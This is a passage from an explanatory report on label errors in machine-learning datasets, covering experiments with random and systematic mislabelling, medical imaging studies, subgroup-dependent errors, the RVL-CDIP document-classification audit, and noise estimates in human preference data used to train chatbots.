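| Labels that are wrong | One wrong class (limit 50%) | Two wrong classes (limit 67%) | Five wrong classes (limit 83%) |
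|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 40% | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| 60% | 22% | 73% | 82% |
| 80% | 5% | 8% | 51% |

Accuracy stays fairly high until the error rate nears the limit, then collapses. When 80% of the labels are moved to a single wrong class, accuracy is worse than random guessing because the network has learned the wrong class.

Some models become erratic before the error rate reaches the limit. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) randomly mislabelled short DNA sequences from three viruses. With three classes, the limit for uniform errors is 67%. The predictions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, began to shift when about 75% of the labels were wrong. A very small neural network became erratic at much lower rates. They ran this experiment only once, so chance may explain some of the erratic results.

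The limit applies separately to each kind of input, so the location of the errors matters. Suppose 10% of the labels in a large, fully separable set of cat and dog photographs are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the correct label remains the majority everywhere. But if they are concentrated in one region, so that slightly more than half of the labels there are wrong, the wrong label becomes the majority for almost 20% of the photographs. Similarly, if mislabelling every pug takes 5% of the labels, the same number of wrong labels could mislead a model about almost 10% of the animals if they made up slightly more than half of the labels in a larger region.

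This explains why a few errors did so much harm when Oyen and colleagues mislabelled the most typical points in their artificial data. They also tried giving every point the same chance of a wrong label, but usually chose a wrong label that was plausible for that point. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those for ordinary class-dependent flips. It therefore mattered more which points had wrong labels than how plausible those labels were, as with the product titles in *AlleNoise*.

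The effect was weaker in real photographs. Oyen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with errors that depended on how each photograph looked. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was within about two points of the earlier results. With 40% wrong, split between two wrong classes, accuracy fell from 86% to 78% for one training method and by 2 to 5 points for three others. Beyond the limit, accuracy often declined more gradually than in the earlier experiment, probably because some kinds of photographs had passed the limit and others had not.

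Rolnick and colleagues also found that the harm from random labels depends on which images carry them. When they added CIFAR-100 pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels to the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy fell only about half as much as when the randomly labeled pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself. Images of pure static with random labels did no noticeable harm. A network can easily distinguish static from photographs, so it can fit those labels without changing its predictions for real pictures.

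The same issue arises with text classifiers. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* argues that people have greatly overestimated how robust these classifiers are to label errors, because studies almost always flip labels without regard to the text, whereas real errors often depend on it.

### Two medical experiments that seem to disagree

In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) trained networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. Each label was a mask marking the tumour's pixels. They distorted the masks in various ways during training and measured how much this lowered the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas.

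| Distortion of the training masks | Fall in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Random warping, typically by 2 pixels | None measurable |
| Random warping, typically by 20 pixels | 4% to 6% |
| Every mask shifted by the same 5 pixels | About 10% |
| Every mask shifted by the same 30 pixels | 27% for one network, about 53% for three others |
| Left part of every tumour missing, half its area on average | 5% to 8% |
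| Random rectangle of any size missing, half the area on average | None |

Vorontsov and Kadoury conclude that networks tolerate unbiased errors fairly well but are sensitive to biased errors, which change the masks in a consistent way. Random warping moves an edge outwards as often as inwards, so the average of the warped outlines is roughly the true outline, while a constant shift moves the average away from it.

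The experiment probably makes random errors look more harmless than they are. A real annotator outlines each tumour once, but Vorontsov and Kadoury distorted each mask afresh every time they fed its scan to the network. Over many passes, the network could average many versions of the same mask.

In another experiment, they randomly swapped masks between scans before training, so the errors stayed the same throughout. This did far more harm than leaving those scans out. They classify the swaps as a biased error, but the swaps are random under this report's definitions, since nothing in a scan predicts which wrong mask it will get. The greater harm is expected, since flipping 5% of the labels in the worked example did as much harm as losing 19% of them.

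The result for the missing left parts shows that networks do not always learn a systematic error completely. A network that found exactly half of every tumour would have a Dice score of 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, a third below a perfect score. The actual loss was only 5% to 8%. Perhaps the networks could not tell where the left part of a tumour ended.

Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, found no significant difference between random and one-sided errors. They trained a network on 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia. For the random errors, they changed between 5% and 25% of the labels in both classes. For the one-sided errors, meant to imitate biased readers, they labelled between 10% and 50% of the normal X-rays "pneumonia" in one condition, and the same share of the pneumonia X-rays "normal" in the other, so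 the overall error rate was again between 5% and 25%.

They measured the network's performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random pneumonia X-ray a higher score than a random normal one. In all three conditions, AUC fell by about half a percentage point for each additional percent of wrong labels, and the rates of decline did not differ significantly (p = 0.74).

The likely explanation is that the one-sided errors were still random within each class. Hibi and colleagues chose at random which normal X-rays to mislabel, so nothing in the image predicted the error. If so, the polling arithmetic should give similar losses in all three conditions. Let η be the original share of "pneumonia" labels among similar X-rays, and ρ the share of all labels that are wrong.

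| Errors | New share of "pneumonia" labels |
|---|---|
| In both classes | (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ |
| Only on normal X-rays | (1 − 2ρ)η + 2ρ |
| Only on pneumonia X-rays | (1 − 2ρ)η |

All three conditions shrink the differences between X-rays by the same factor, 1 − 2ρ. Between conditions, the shares differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the order of the X-rays, and AUC depends only on that order. The losses should therefore be nearly equal, which matches the measurements.

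Accuracy could have shown a difference that AUC cannot. When half of the normal X-rays are labelled "pneumonia", a clearly normal X-ray is equally likely to have either label, so a classifier that picks the more common label has no basis for choosing. When 25% of the labels in each class are wrong, the right label is still three times as common as the wrong one.

The study was also too small to rule out a real difference. Hibi and colleagues trained the network five times per condition, apparently on the same corrupted labels each time. They also tested a second version of the network, with a penalty for giving different predictions on altered copies of the same image. Its AUC fell by 0.37 points for each 1% of errors on normal X-rays and by 0.06 points for each 1% of random errors. The gap would be almost 8 points at an error rate of 25%, yet the difference was not statistically significant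 (p = 0.18).

The two medical studies tested different kinds of error, so their results don't contradict each other. Hibi and colleagues list as a limitation that the errors in their study were unrelated to the images. They expect that if all readers shared the same bias, the network would learn it, and correcting it would be nearly impossible. They recommend testing on an external dataset to find such biases.

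### Errors that affect one group of people

*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) tested both random label errors and errors that depend on the input. The researchers used 15 tabular datasets, including medical, financial and social records, and trained 22 types of model. In some tests, they flipped up to 50% of the training labels at random. In others, they picked a subgroup, such as poor people in a dataset on high blood pressure, and flipped 30% of that subgroup's labels, mostly in one direction, which made only about 7% of all labels wrong.

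Random flips did little harm to most of the better models. When 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, the average accuracy of CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. Its AUC fell further, from 84.0% to 78.8%. The AUC of ResNet, a neural network, fell from 81.0% to 76.9%, a relative loss of 5%. When the errors were in one subgroup, about 7% wrong labels were enough to lower ResNet's AUC by 4.4%.

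In ambiguous datasets like these, one-sided errors can change which label is more common even when most of a subgroup's labels are still right, as the worked example showed. If 30% of the positive labels of poor patients become negative, a risk of p appears as 0.7p in the labels. A model that predicts the more common label will therefore change its prediction from positive to negative for every poor patient whose risk is between 50% and 71%.

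The errors also change how patients rank by risk. A poor patient with a risk of 80% appears to have a risk of 56%, and ranks below a wealthier patient with a risk of 60%. The one-sided errors in the X-ray study affected a whole class equally, so they left the ranking unchanged. When errors affect only one subgroup, AUC can fall even with unlimited data.

Label errors in a small subgroup can do serious harm while barely changing overall accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also corrupted labels only for people who met two conditions. In an unemployment dataset, the conditions were race and migration status, and 4.4% of people met both. CatBoost's accuracy changed by only 0.12%, but some gaps between groups grew by up to 700% across the models tested. The gaps were in how often positive predictions were right and in the share of actual positive cases a model found. A percentage that large can come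 from a very small initial gap.

When the label errors were in a single subgroup of the same dataset, the difference between groups in the share of positive cases that logistic regression identified rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. Accuracy stayed at about 97% for most models, but only about 3% of the people are in the positive class, so a model could reach that accuracy without identifying any of them.

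Random flips can also affect groups unequally. In a dataset on colleges, flipping 30% of labels at random nearly doubled one simple model's gap in error rates between veterans and others, from 0.065 to 0.124. In other datasets, random flips slightly reduced such gaps. Groups are probably affected unequally because positive cases are rarer in some of them, and the same flip rate hides more of the signal in those groups.

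Changing the model helped only partly. When errors affected one subgroup, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, lost a third less AUC than XGBoost, which is built from decision trees, but the transformer's results depended more on its settings. Models designed to treat groups equally also remained vulnerable, even though Jackson and colleagues gave them information about which feature the errors depended on. When the errors depended on two conditions, these models helped only if they were set to protect the affected group.

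Jackson and colleagues recommend checking a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup. A random sample of 1,000 people from the unemployment dataset would include only about 44 who met both conditions, so sampling that group separately would find its errors with much less work. But someone first has to suspect that the combination of race and migration status matters.

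## RVL-CDIP: 400,000 documents with systematic label errors

If people check every label, they don't have to guess which group to sample. Few teams have the resources to do this, but Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach led a full review of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages. Their audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, appeared in October 2026.

*Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval* (Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis, 2015) introduced RVL-CDIP for training networks to recognise a page's document type. The dataset has 16 categories of equal size, such as letter, memo, invoice and resume. The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Someone, probably staff at the library that hosted the archive, had tagged each document with a type, and the dataset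 uses these tags as labels.

Harley and colleagues chose the categories partly because each had at least 25,000 examples in the archive. They warned that some tags were missing or wrong and that the categories overlapped, but they did not define them, so for eleven years nobody could look up whether a scanned cheque belonged under "budget" or "invoice". The dataset still became the standard test for document classifiers. Of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested classification only on RVL-CDIP.

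### Writing the rules and checking every page

Larson and Leach had to define the categories before they could count errors. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and wrote criteria that described what they found. When the same kind of document appeared in two categories, they compared how common it was in each. Cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget" and counted every cheque labelled "invoice" as an error.

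Seven student volunteers then spent about two years comparing all 400,000 pages with the criteria. They worked through batches of 1,000 pages from one category and marked each label as right, wrong or unsure. The project lead rechecked every "wrong" or "unsure" judgment but only a sample of the "right" ones, so the review probably missed more errors than it falsely reported. On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the reviewers' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly high, but the reviewers may still have disagreed about many borderline pages.

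The reviewers found errors in 10.5% of the labels. The rate varied from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters.

| Original label | No category fits | A different category fits | Several categories fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Memo | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
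| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

They could not determine whether another 1.0% of the labels were correct. The error rate is 9.0% excluding pages that fit several categories, which are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. About half of all the errors are on pages that fit none of the 16 labels.

### Errors with a direction

Of the 3,878 letters that the reviewers moved to another category, 3,253 (83.9%) were memos. They moved only 92 pages from "memo" to "letter". Most of the relabelled invoices (86.7%) were budget documents, and most of the relabelled scientific publications (91.8%) were news articles. If the errors had been uniform flips, each of the 15 other categories would have received about 7% of the pages moved out of a given category.

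Random flips at unequal rates would also favor one direction, but a model could still learn the right label from the about 23,000 memos that have it. Instead, models trained on the original labels mostly repeat the errors. The test set contains 1,166 pages that the reviewers moved to another category. LayoutLMv3, a network that reads a page's text, layout and image, predicted the original label for 75.8% of them and the corrected label for 15.7%. These pages must therefore share features that predict the wrong label.

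About 48% of the 1,166 pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, so a model can memorize the label it saw there. Near-duplicates can't explain every repeated error, because LayoutLMv3 repeated the error on far more than 48% of the pages.

During the lawsuits, the parties stamped number codes on the pages they handed over, and 92% of the pages carry such a code. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label, perhaps because they came from the same files. A classifier that used only the codes predicted the label correctly 69% of the time. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image networks lost 11.6 to 18.3 points of accuracy on pages where the reviewers had found no single right category or remained unsure, but only 2.2 to 3.6 points on all other pages. The networks had evidently used the codes mainly to predict labels that the content of the page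 did not support, so a label that looks arbitrary to a reader can still be predictable for a model.

The clearest case is a placeholder that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, and 375 of these are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for each of the 54 placeholders in the test set. Eleven of the placeholders had a different label. A detector that looks for disagreement between predictions and labels would flag those 11 and miss the other 43, although none of the 54 shows an advertisement.

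### How a model can score 98.8%

The highest published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, by a model called LayoutLLM. Its predictions differ from the labels on 480 of the 40,000 test pages. But a model that correctly classified all 1,166 relabelled pages would differ from the original label on each, so it could score at most 97.1%.

LayoutLLM must therefore have repeated the original label on at least 686 of these pages, or 59%. The reviewers found 4,317 errors of all kinds in the test set, and LayoutLLM must have matched at least 3,837 of those labels, or 89%. Both minimums assume that all 480 of its mismatches fell on the faulty labels being counted. The exact numbers are unknown because LayoutLLM's developers have not released its weights.

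So validation error can fall below what a perfect classifier would get, as it did with the pugs. On this benchmark, an improvement in accuracy from 97% to 98.8% must come at least partly from better predicting the labellers' mistakes.

### What repairing the labels changed

To measure the effect of the label errors alone, Larson and Leach corrected the 1,166 test labels and removed the 3,553 test pages that had no single settled category. They scored models trained on the original labels against this corrected test set. Then they corrected the training labels in the same way and retrained 13 of the models. They left the duplicates and the codes in place throughout.

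| Model | Original labels | Corrected test labels only | Corrected training and test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 95.2% | 94.9% | not retrained |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Linear classifier, text and image features | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| DiT, an image network | 92.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% |
| Linear classifier, text only | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% |

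Correcting only the test labels lowered the accuracy of the two best models, even though it also removed thousands of pages that nobody could classify properly. Simpler models gained, and the linear classifier with text and image features rose from fifth to second among the 15 models trained on RVL-CDIP. The simplest model in the table repeated the original label on 57% of the relabelled pages, compared with 76% for LayoutLMv3, so it had learned fewer of the mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues had seen a similar difference between small and large networks on ImageNet.

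Retraining on corrected labels raised every model's accuracy, to between 2.7 and 4.5 points above its original score. It also put LayoutLMv3 back in first place among the retrained models, where the original ranking had placed it. The linear classifier with both kinds of features still overtook LayoutLM.

The label errors did more harm on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages, most of them newer than anything in the archive, and labelled them by the same criteria. On these, corrected training labels raised the accuracy of image networks by 10 to 16 points, compared with at most 4 points on the original benchmark. LayoutLMv3's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it learned to recognise handwriting. It identified 16% to 31% of the handwritten pages when trained on the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% when trained on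 the corrected ones. In the original dataset, 1,772 handwritten pages had other labels, such as "scientific report" or "budget", which may have trained the model to ignore the handwriting.

This comparison slightly favours the corrected labels, because the same people wrote the criteria and labelled the new pages. But they included only clear examples, so their decisions about borderline documents should matter little.

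### Duplicates, codes and text recognition

RVL-CDIP has other defects that affect scores. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. With the original labels, models score 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the remaining test pages. Removing the codes from both training and test pages lowers scores by at most another point.

When Larson and Leach repaired the labels, removed the codes and left out the duplicates together, LayoutLMv3's accuracy rose by 1.7 points, to 96.5%. The changes from making each repair separately (+2.7, −0.3 and −1.8 points, respectively) sum to only about half a point. The main reason for the difference is that doubtful labels are more common among pages without a duplicate, 13.1% compared with 9.4%. With the original labels, part of the drop in accuracy from leaving out duplicates is therefore due to label errors. After all three repairs, the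 three best retrained models rank in the same order as after label repair alone.

For some models, the choice of text-recognition software affects accuracy more than any of these repairs. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so every team has to extract the text itself. Switching from the free program Tesseract to Amazon's Textract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, and correcting the labels hardly changed that gain.

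### Confident learning on the test pages

To test how many of these errors confident learning can find, Larson and Leach ran it on the test set with probabilities from 11 networks, each trained on the original training labels. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the network. The reviewers had found an error or remained unsure on 11.8%. Between 40% and 57% of the labels it flagged were among these doubtful ones, but it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the doubtful labels. It found the fewest with probabilities from LayoutLMv3, the most accurate network. Among letters, where 30.7% of the test labels were doubtful, it found about one in eight of the doubtful labels.

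Choosing a different threshold would not have helped much. When Larson and Leach took the 4,719 most suspicious labels, the same number as were doubtful, they still missed 60% to 65% of the doubtful ones. A random selection of that size would have missed 88%. Confident learning did somewhat better in Pickler and colleagues' benchmark on the majority labels for CIFAR-10, which had a similar error rate, although the networks and data differ.

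The networks had not trained on the test labels, but that doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the pugs, because the same kinds of labelling errors occur in the training, validation and test data. A network that has learned to call a certain kind of memo a letter also does so on the test pages, where such memos are labelled as letters too.

About half of the errors are on pages that fit no category, where a model has no better label to suggest. These pages explain little of confident learning's poor performance, because it did almost as badly on pages with a known correction, finding 11% to 26% of them. When it flagged one of these, the network predicted the corrected label 67% to 89% of the time, so the flags are useful to a reviewer even though the list misses most errors. Larson and Leach treat the failure of confident learning on systematic errors as a hypothesis with good support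 from a single dataset.

### A sample compared with the full review

Checking a sample takes much less work than checking every page and gives nearly the same overall error rate. For their 2023 paper *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Lim and Leach checked 16,000 training pages, 1,000 from each category. They estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong and that another 1.7% of pages had several valid labels. On the training set, the full review found 9.0% wrong and 1.5% with several valid labels. The 0.9-point difference in wrong labels is about twice the sample's margin of error.

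Error rates changed more in individual categories than overall. No category had a rate above 16.9% in the 2023 sample, but in the full review 30.8% of letters were mislabeled, even excluding the ambiguous ones. A sample of 1,000 pages has a margin of error of about two points at these rates, so the reviewers must have judged letters differently the second time. Letters are one sixteenth of the dataset, so a 14-point rise there adds 0.9 points to the overall rate, which is the entire difference between the two studies.

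Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns are visible only across many documents. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and it took a long time to notice that they are more common under "presentation". Larson and Leach also acknowledge that the team knew the dataset better by then.

The result for letters shows how much a systematic error can depend on how the category is defined. According to the criteria, the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and another team might draw it elsewhere. If the library staff consistently filed certain memos as letters, their labels were right by their own rule. Larson and Leach therefore describe the 10.5% as errors relative to their published criteria. Random errors are easier to agree on, because the person who made one would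 usually correct it when asked.

### Evidence that does not come from the labels

With a written definition of a category, reviewers can judge a label wrong even if the original labellers often made the same choice. Independent reviewers can apply the definition without knowing how those labellers usually decided. The reviewers of RVL-CDIP were not fully independent in this sense, because they saw the recorded labels and the criteria were partly based on how the labels were already used.

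A model that has never trained on the labels can provide a separate check on them. Larson and Leach tested several such models, which received only the 16 category names. One of them, Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options, matched 72.1% of all test labels when given the page images, and 79.0% of those the reviewers had no doubts about. These figures imply that it did not match about 80% of the doubtful labels. The same calculation gives 23% for LayoutLMv3.

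Jev disagreed with about 11,200 labels, and only a third of those were doubtful, so its disagreements would not be a precise list of errors. Its rate is high partly because a model without access to the labelling habits will rarely predict the recorded label of a page that fits no category. But reviewing 28% of the pages to find 80% of the doubtful labels would still be much less work than reviewing everything. Confident learning would give a reviewer a shorter list but would miss more than three quarters of the doubtful labels.

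An auditor can use provenance, the record of where data came from and how people processed it, to look for likely faults before training a model. Larson and Leach trace most of RVL-CDIP's defects to its origin in lawsuits. People added the tags afterwards for indexing, scanned some pages more than once and stamped codes on them. Traces of this processing can also help a model repeat the errors, as the codes did.

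### When independent sources can outvote an error

Manoj and colleagues use redundancy, which means having several answers to the same question, to find errors in numbers that software extracts from scientific papers. Their main example is a database of how much a voltage changes the way various crystals bend light. The software may lose a decimal point, misread a unit or attach a number to the wrong material.

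Suppose five papers report the same property as 30, 31, 32, 33 and 320, where the last value should have been 32.0. The median is 32, and 320 stands out. Manoj and colleagues measure this with a score based on logarithms, so that a factor of ten counts the same at any size:

Score = 0.6745 × (log value − median log value) / typical distance from the median

The typical distance is the median of all the distances, with a minimum that allows for ordinary differences between laboratories. They flag values whose score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. With the minimum of 0.03 from their experiments, the value 320 has a score of about 22, and the other four values have scores between −1 and 1.

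Now suppose three of the five papers copied the faulty 320 from one source, and the other two measured 31 and 33. The median is 320, so the method flags the two correct values. Both are about a tenth of the median, so a rule that repairs lost decimal points would produce 310 and 330 as suggested corrections. Adding more papers would not help if they copied the same number.

A database can solve this case by recording where each paper got its number. If all three papers took it from one source, they count as a single report. That leaves 31, 33 and 320, and the faulty value is an outlier again. In its latest run, Manoj and colleagues' software held back or rejected 86 values because they seemed to be quotations or comparisons instead of a paper's own results. The team proposes tracing citations so that ten papers quoting one value count as one source, but has not yet tested how well this works.

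An outside constraint can catch an error that tracing citations can't, such as software misreading a unit in the same way in every paper. The laws of physics link some properties of a crystal, so two of them may determine a third. In one case, two values from a paper implied that a coefficient for how much a crystal deforms under voltage should be 103. The stored value was 10.73, almost ten times too small, because the software had mistaken one unit for another. The equation would reveal this error even if it affected every paper in the database, because the check doesn't depend on how many reports agree.

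Such checks work on real data, although they miss errors that look physically possible. Manoj and colleagues compared 112 values that their software had accepted from three papers with a hand-compiled reference set. Thirty were defective, and checks that did not use the reference set caught 21 of them. Many of the nine they missed were correct numbers recorded under the wrong property, but physically possible for either one.

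They also built an artificial collection of about 1,300 reports on 400 materials, in which 15% of the values were wrong.

| Method | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several reports of the same property | 58% | 98% |
| Equation linking several properties | 33% | 99.8% |
| Model trained on similar materials | 72% | 84% |
| All methods, with a check for impossible values | 81% | 85% |

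Comparing reports was useless for materials with only one or two, but it found 86% of the errors for materials with more than ten. The equation was limited mainly by missing data, and it caught 82% of the errors in reports that gave all the values it needed.

The combined methods found 78% of the errors that spread by copying. This is not strong evidence that they can handle a mistake most sources share, because each wrong value had only two to four copies and was often still in the minority. The data were also easier to predict than real measurements, which helped the model.

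Written criteria can help check the labels of office documents, which have no equations to satisfy. According to Larson and Leach's criteria, memos often have "TO", "FROM" and "SUBJECT" headings, and letters commonly open with "Dear". A program could search for pages labelled "letter" that have memo headings and no "Dear". The audit did not test a rule like this. The rule would miss memos without headings and flag some genuine letters, but how common an error was would not affect whether the rule flagged it.

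## Human preference data: random flips where people already disagree

Written criteria can settle whether a page is a memo, but not which of two holiday suggestions someone would prefer. Chatbot developers collect many preference labels. An annotator reads a conversation and two possible replies, then marks one reply as better. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 161,000 such training pairs, labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness.

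Reasonable people often prefer different replies. If 70 out of 100 people prefer reply A, the labels from the other 30 are also correct, because they record what those people prefer. A model that always predicts the majority choice still disagrees with 30% of these labels. Preference data therefore resembles dataset C in the worked example, where existing error is high and comes from ambiguity. A label is wrong if the annotator would take it back when asked, for example because they misread a reply or clicked the wrong button.

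### From pairs of replies to a trained model

The standard method first trains a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred reply has a much higher score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

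Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the score with

r(reply) = β × log(reply's probability under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

The loss falls as the new model makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This score comes from solving the reinforcement learning problem exactly and substituting the solution into the reward model's loss, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

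Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two replies have true scores that differ by 1, about 27% of people choose the lower-scoring one. Even a perfect reward model's rankings would then differ from about 27% of the labels on such pairs.

### What the noise estimates for HH-RLHF measure

Published estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF include 25%, from two different methods, and 39%. All of them count disagreements between labels and models.

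For the first, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels with eight high-ranking reward models from other developers. On 7.1% of the pairs, no model agreed with the label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. Together these make up almost 26% of all pairs, including 39% of the harmlessness pairs and 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

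Three annotators then reread 160 of the pairs. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator preferred the response that said to ask the dog over the one that suggested a dog bed, but all eight reward models scored the dog bed response higher. The original label is probably a mistake, though the annotator may have chosen that response because it was funny.

Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs where the new annotators sided with all eight models against the label, and attributed 64% of them to clear mislabelling. Even if that rate held for every pair whose label no reward model agreed with, clear mistakes in this group would make up less than 5% of the dataset. This is far below 25%, although the sample included only 40 pairs from the group and the other groups surely contain some mistakes too.

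Much of the remaining disagreement had legitimate causes. Some annotators preferred a direct answer and others a follow-up question, and for some requests, such as those for travel tips, the better reply depended on personal taste. In many harmlessness pairs, both replies were bad, such as when both gave usable advice on cheating in exams. The original annotators still had to pick one, so these labels may be close to random. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option.

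They also cleaned the dataset by flipping the labels that no reward model agreed with and removing the harmlessness pairs with low agreement. A chatbot trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also matched 83% of its test labels, up from 72%. If the test labels were cleaned the same way, part of this increase is automatic, because the cleaning targets labels that models disagree with.

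The other 25% figure comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, flipped the 25% that differed from its predictions, and used the result as the ground truth in their experiments. The figure is therefore the reward model's error rate on the original labels it was trained on.

To justify the flips, they trained one chatbot on the original labels and one on the flipped labels. The chatbot trained on the flipped labels beat the starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, and the one trained on the original labels beat it in 51.0%. They infer that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. But flipping could help even if every original label were right. Where people split 70 to 30, flipping can turn the split into 100 to 0, which is much easier to learn from. It also erases the minority's preference and doesn't remove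 any bias the reward model has learned.

The 39% figure comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, software that implements confident learning, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items. The total is almost exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the software presumably scored each reply separately. People prefer a mediocre reply to a bad one but not to a good one, so its label is hard to predict from the reply alone. The same software flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual replies. Much of the 39% probably results from leaving out the other reply in each pair.

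So a model's disagreement with a label does not prove the label wrong, because the annotator may belong to a minority, the replies may be equally good, or the model may be biased. Agreement doesn't prove a label right either, since models and annotators can share a bias. Disagreement among annotators can also be useful in training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Davani and colleagues in which models that kept each annotator's view separate could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

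### How far random flips move the score

Suppose a reward model matches 70% of held-out pairs, and a software bug then flips 10% of those labels at random. The formula from the worked example gives

New error = 0.30 + 0.10 × (1 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.34

The match rate falls only to 66%. For a model that had matched 95% of the labels, it would fall to 86%. A preference label has only two possible values, so flipping one that the model had failed to match always creates a match, which offsets the drop as much as possible.

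A developer who knew the original 70% accuracy exactly would need about 1,050 held-out pairs to detect the drop reliably. Finding the flipped labels would be harder. If the original 30% error came entirely from ambiguity, only about one in five of the labels the model disagreed with would be a flip.

### Training on random ratings

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how random labels in the training data affect a reward model. They used HelpSteer2, where people compared the first reply in each pair with the second on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced between 25% and 100% of the ratings with random ones, trained a model on them, and tested it on two benchmarks whose labels they left unchanged. In a second set of runs, they instead moved ratings by one level, which they call a systematic shift.

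| Ratings changed | Random ratings, RewardBench | Random ratings, RM-Bench | One-level shift, RewardBench | One-level shift, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that with 25% random ratings, performance matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost four points. They seem to have trained only one model per condition, and the shift results on RewardBench vary by about four points without any trend, so chance could explain a drop of that size.

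The model still learned a lot when 75% of the ratings were random because many random ratings are right by chance. Three of the seven possible ratings favour the wrong reply, so replacing 75% of the ratings reverses about 32% of clear preferences. Another 11% become ties, and 57% favour the right reply. The right reply's lead, 57% minus 32%, is a quarter of what it was. By the polling arithmetic, the roughly 8,700 training pairs are about as informative as 540 pairs with their original ratings, which helps explain the lower accuracy. With 100% random ratings there is no lead, and accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

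Random ratings should affect clear preferences less than close ones, and the results by category fit this. With 50% random ratings, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy on its harder chat questions fell from 72.8% to 63.6%. Afsharrad and colleagues also suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal.

Surprisingly, the "systematic" shift did almost no harm, even when it was applied to every rating. It moved each affected rating up or down one level with equal probability, so a +3 either stayed at +3 or became +2, and a +1 became a tie or +2. This did little harm because no rating moved from one side of zero to the other, so the shift never reversed which reply was better. The direction of the shift was also random, unlike the errors in the mislabelled pugs, so the errors mostly cancelled out.

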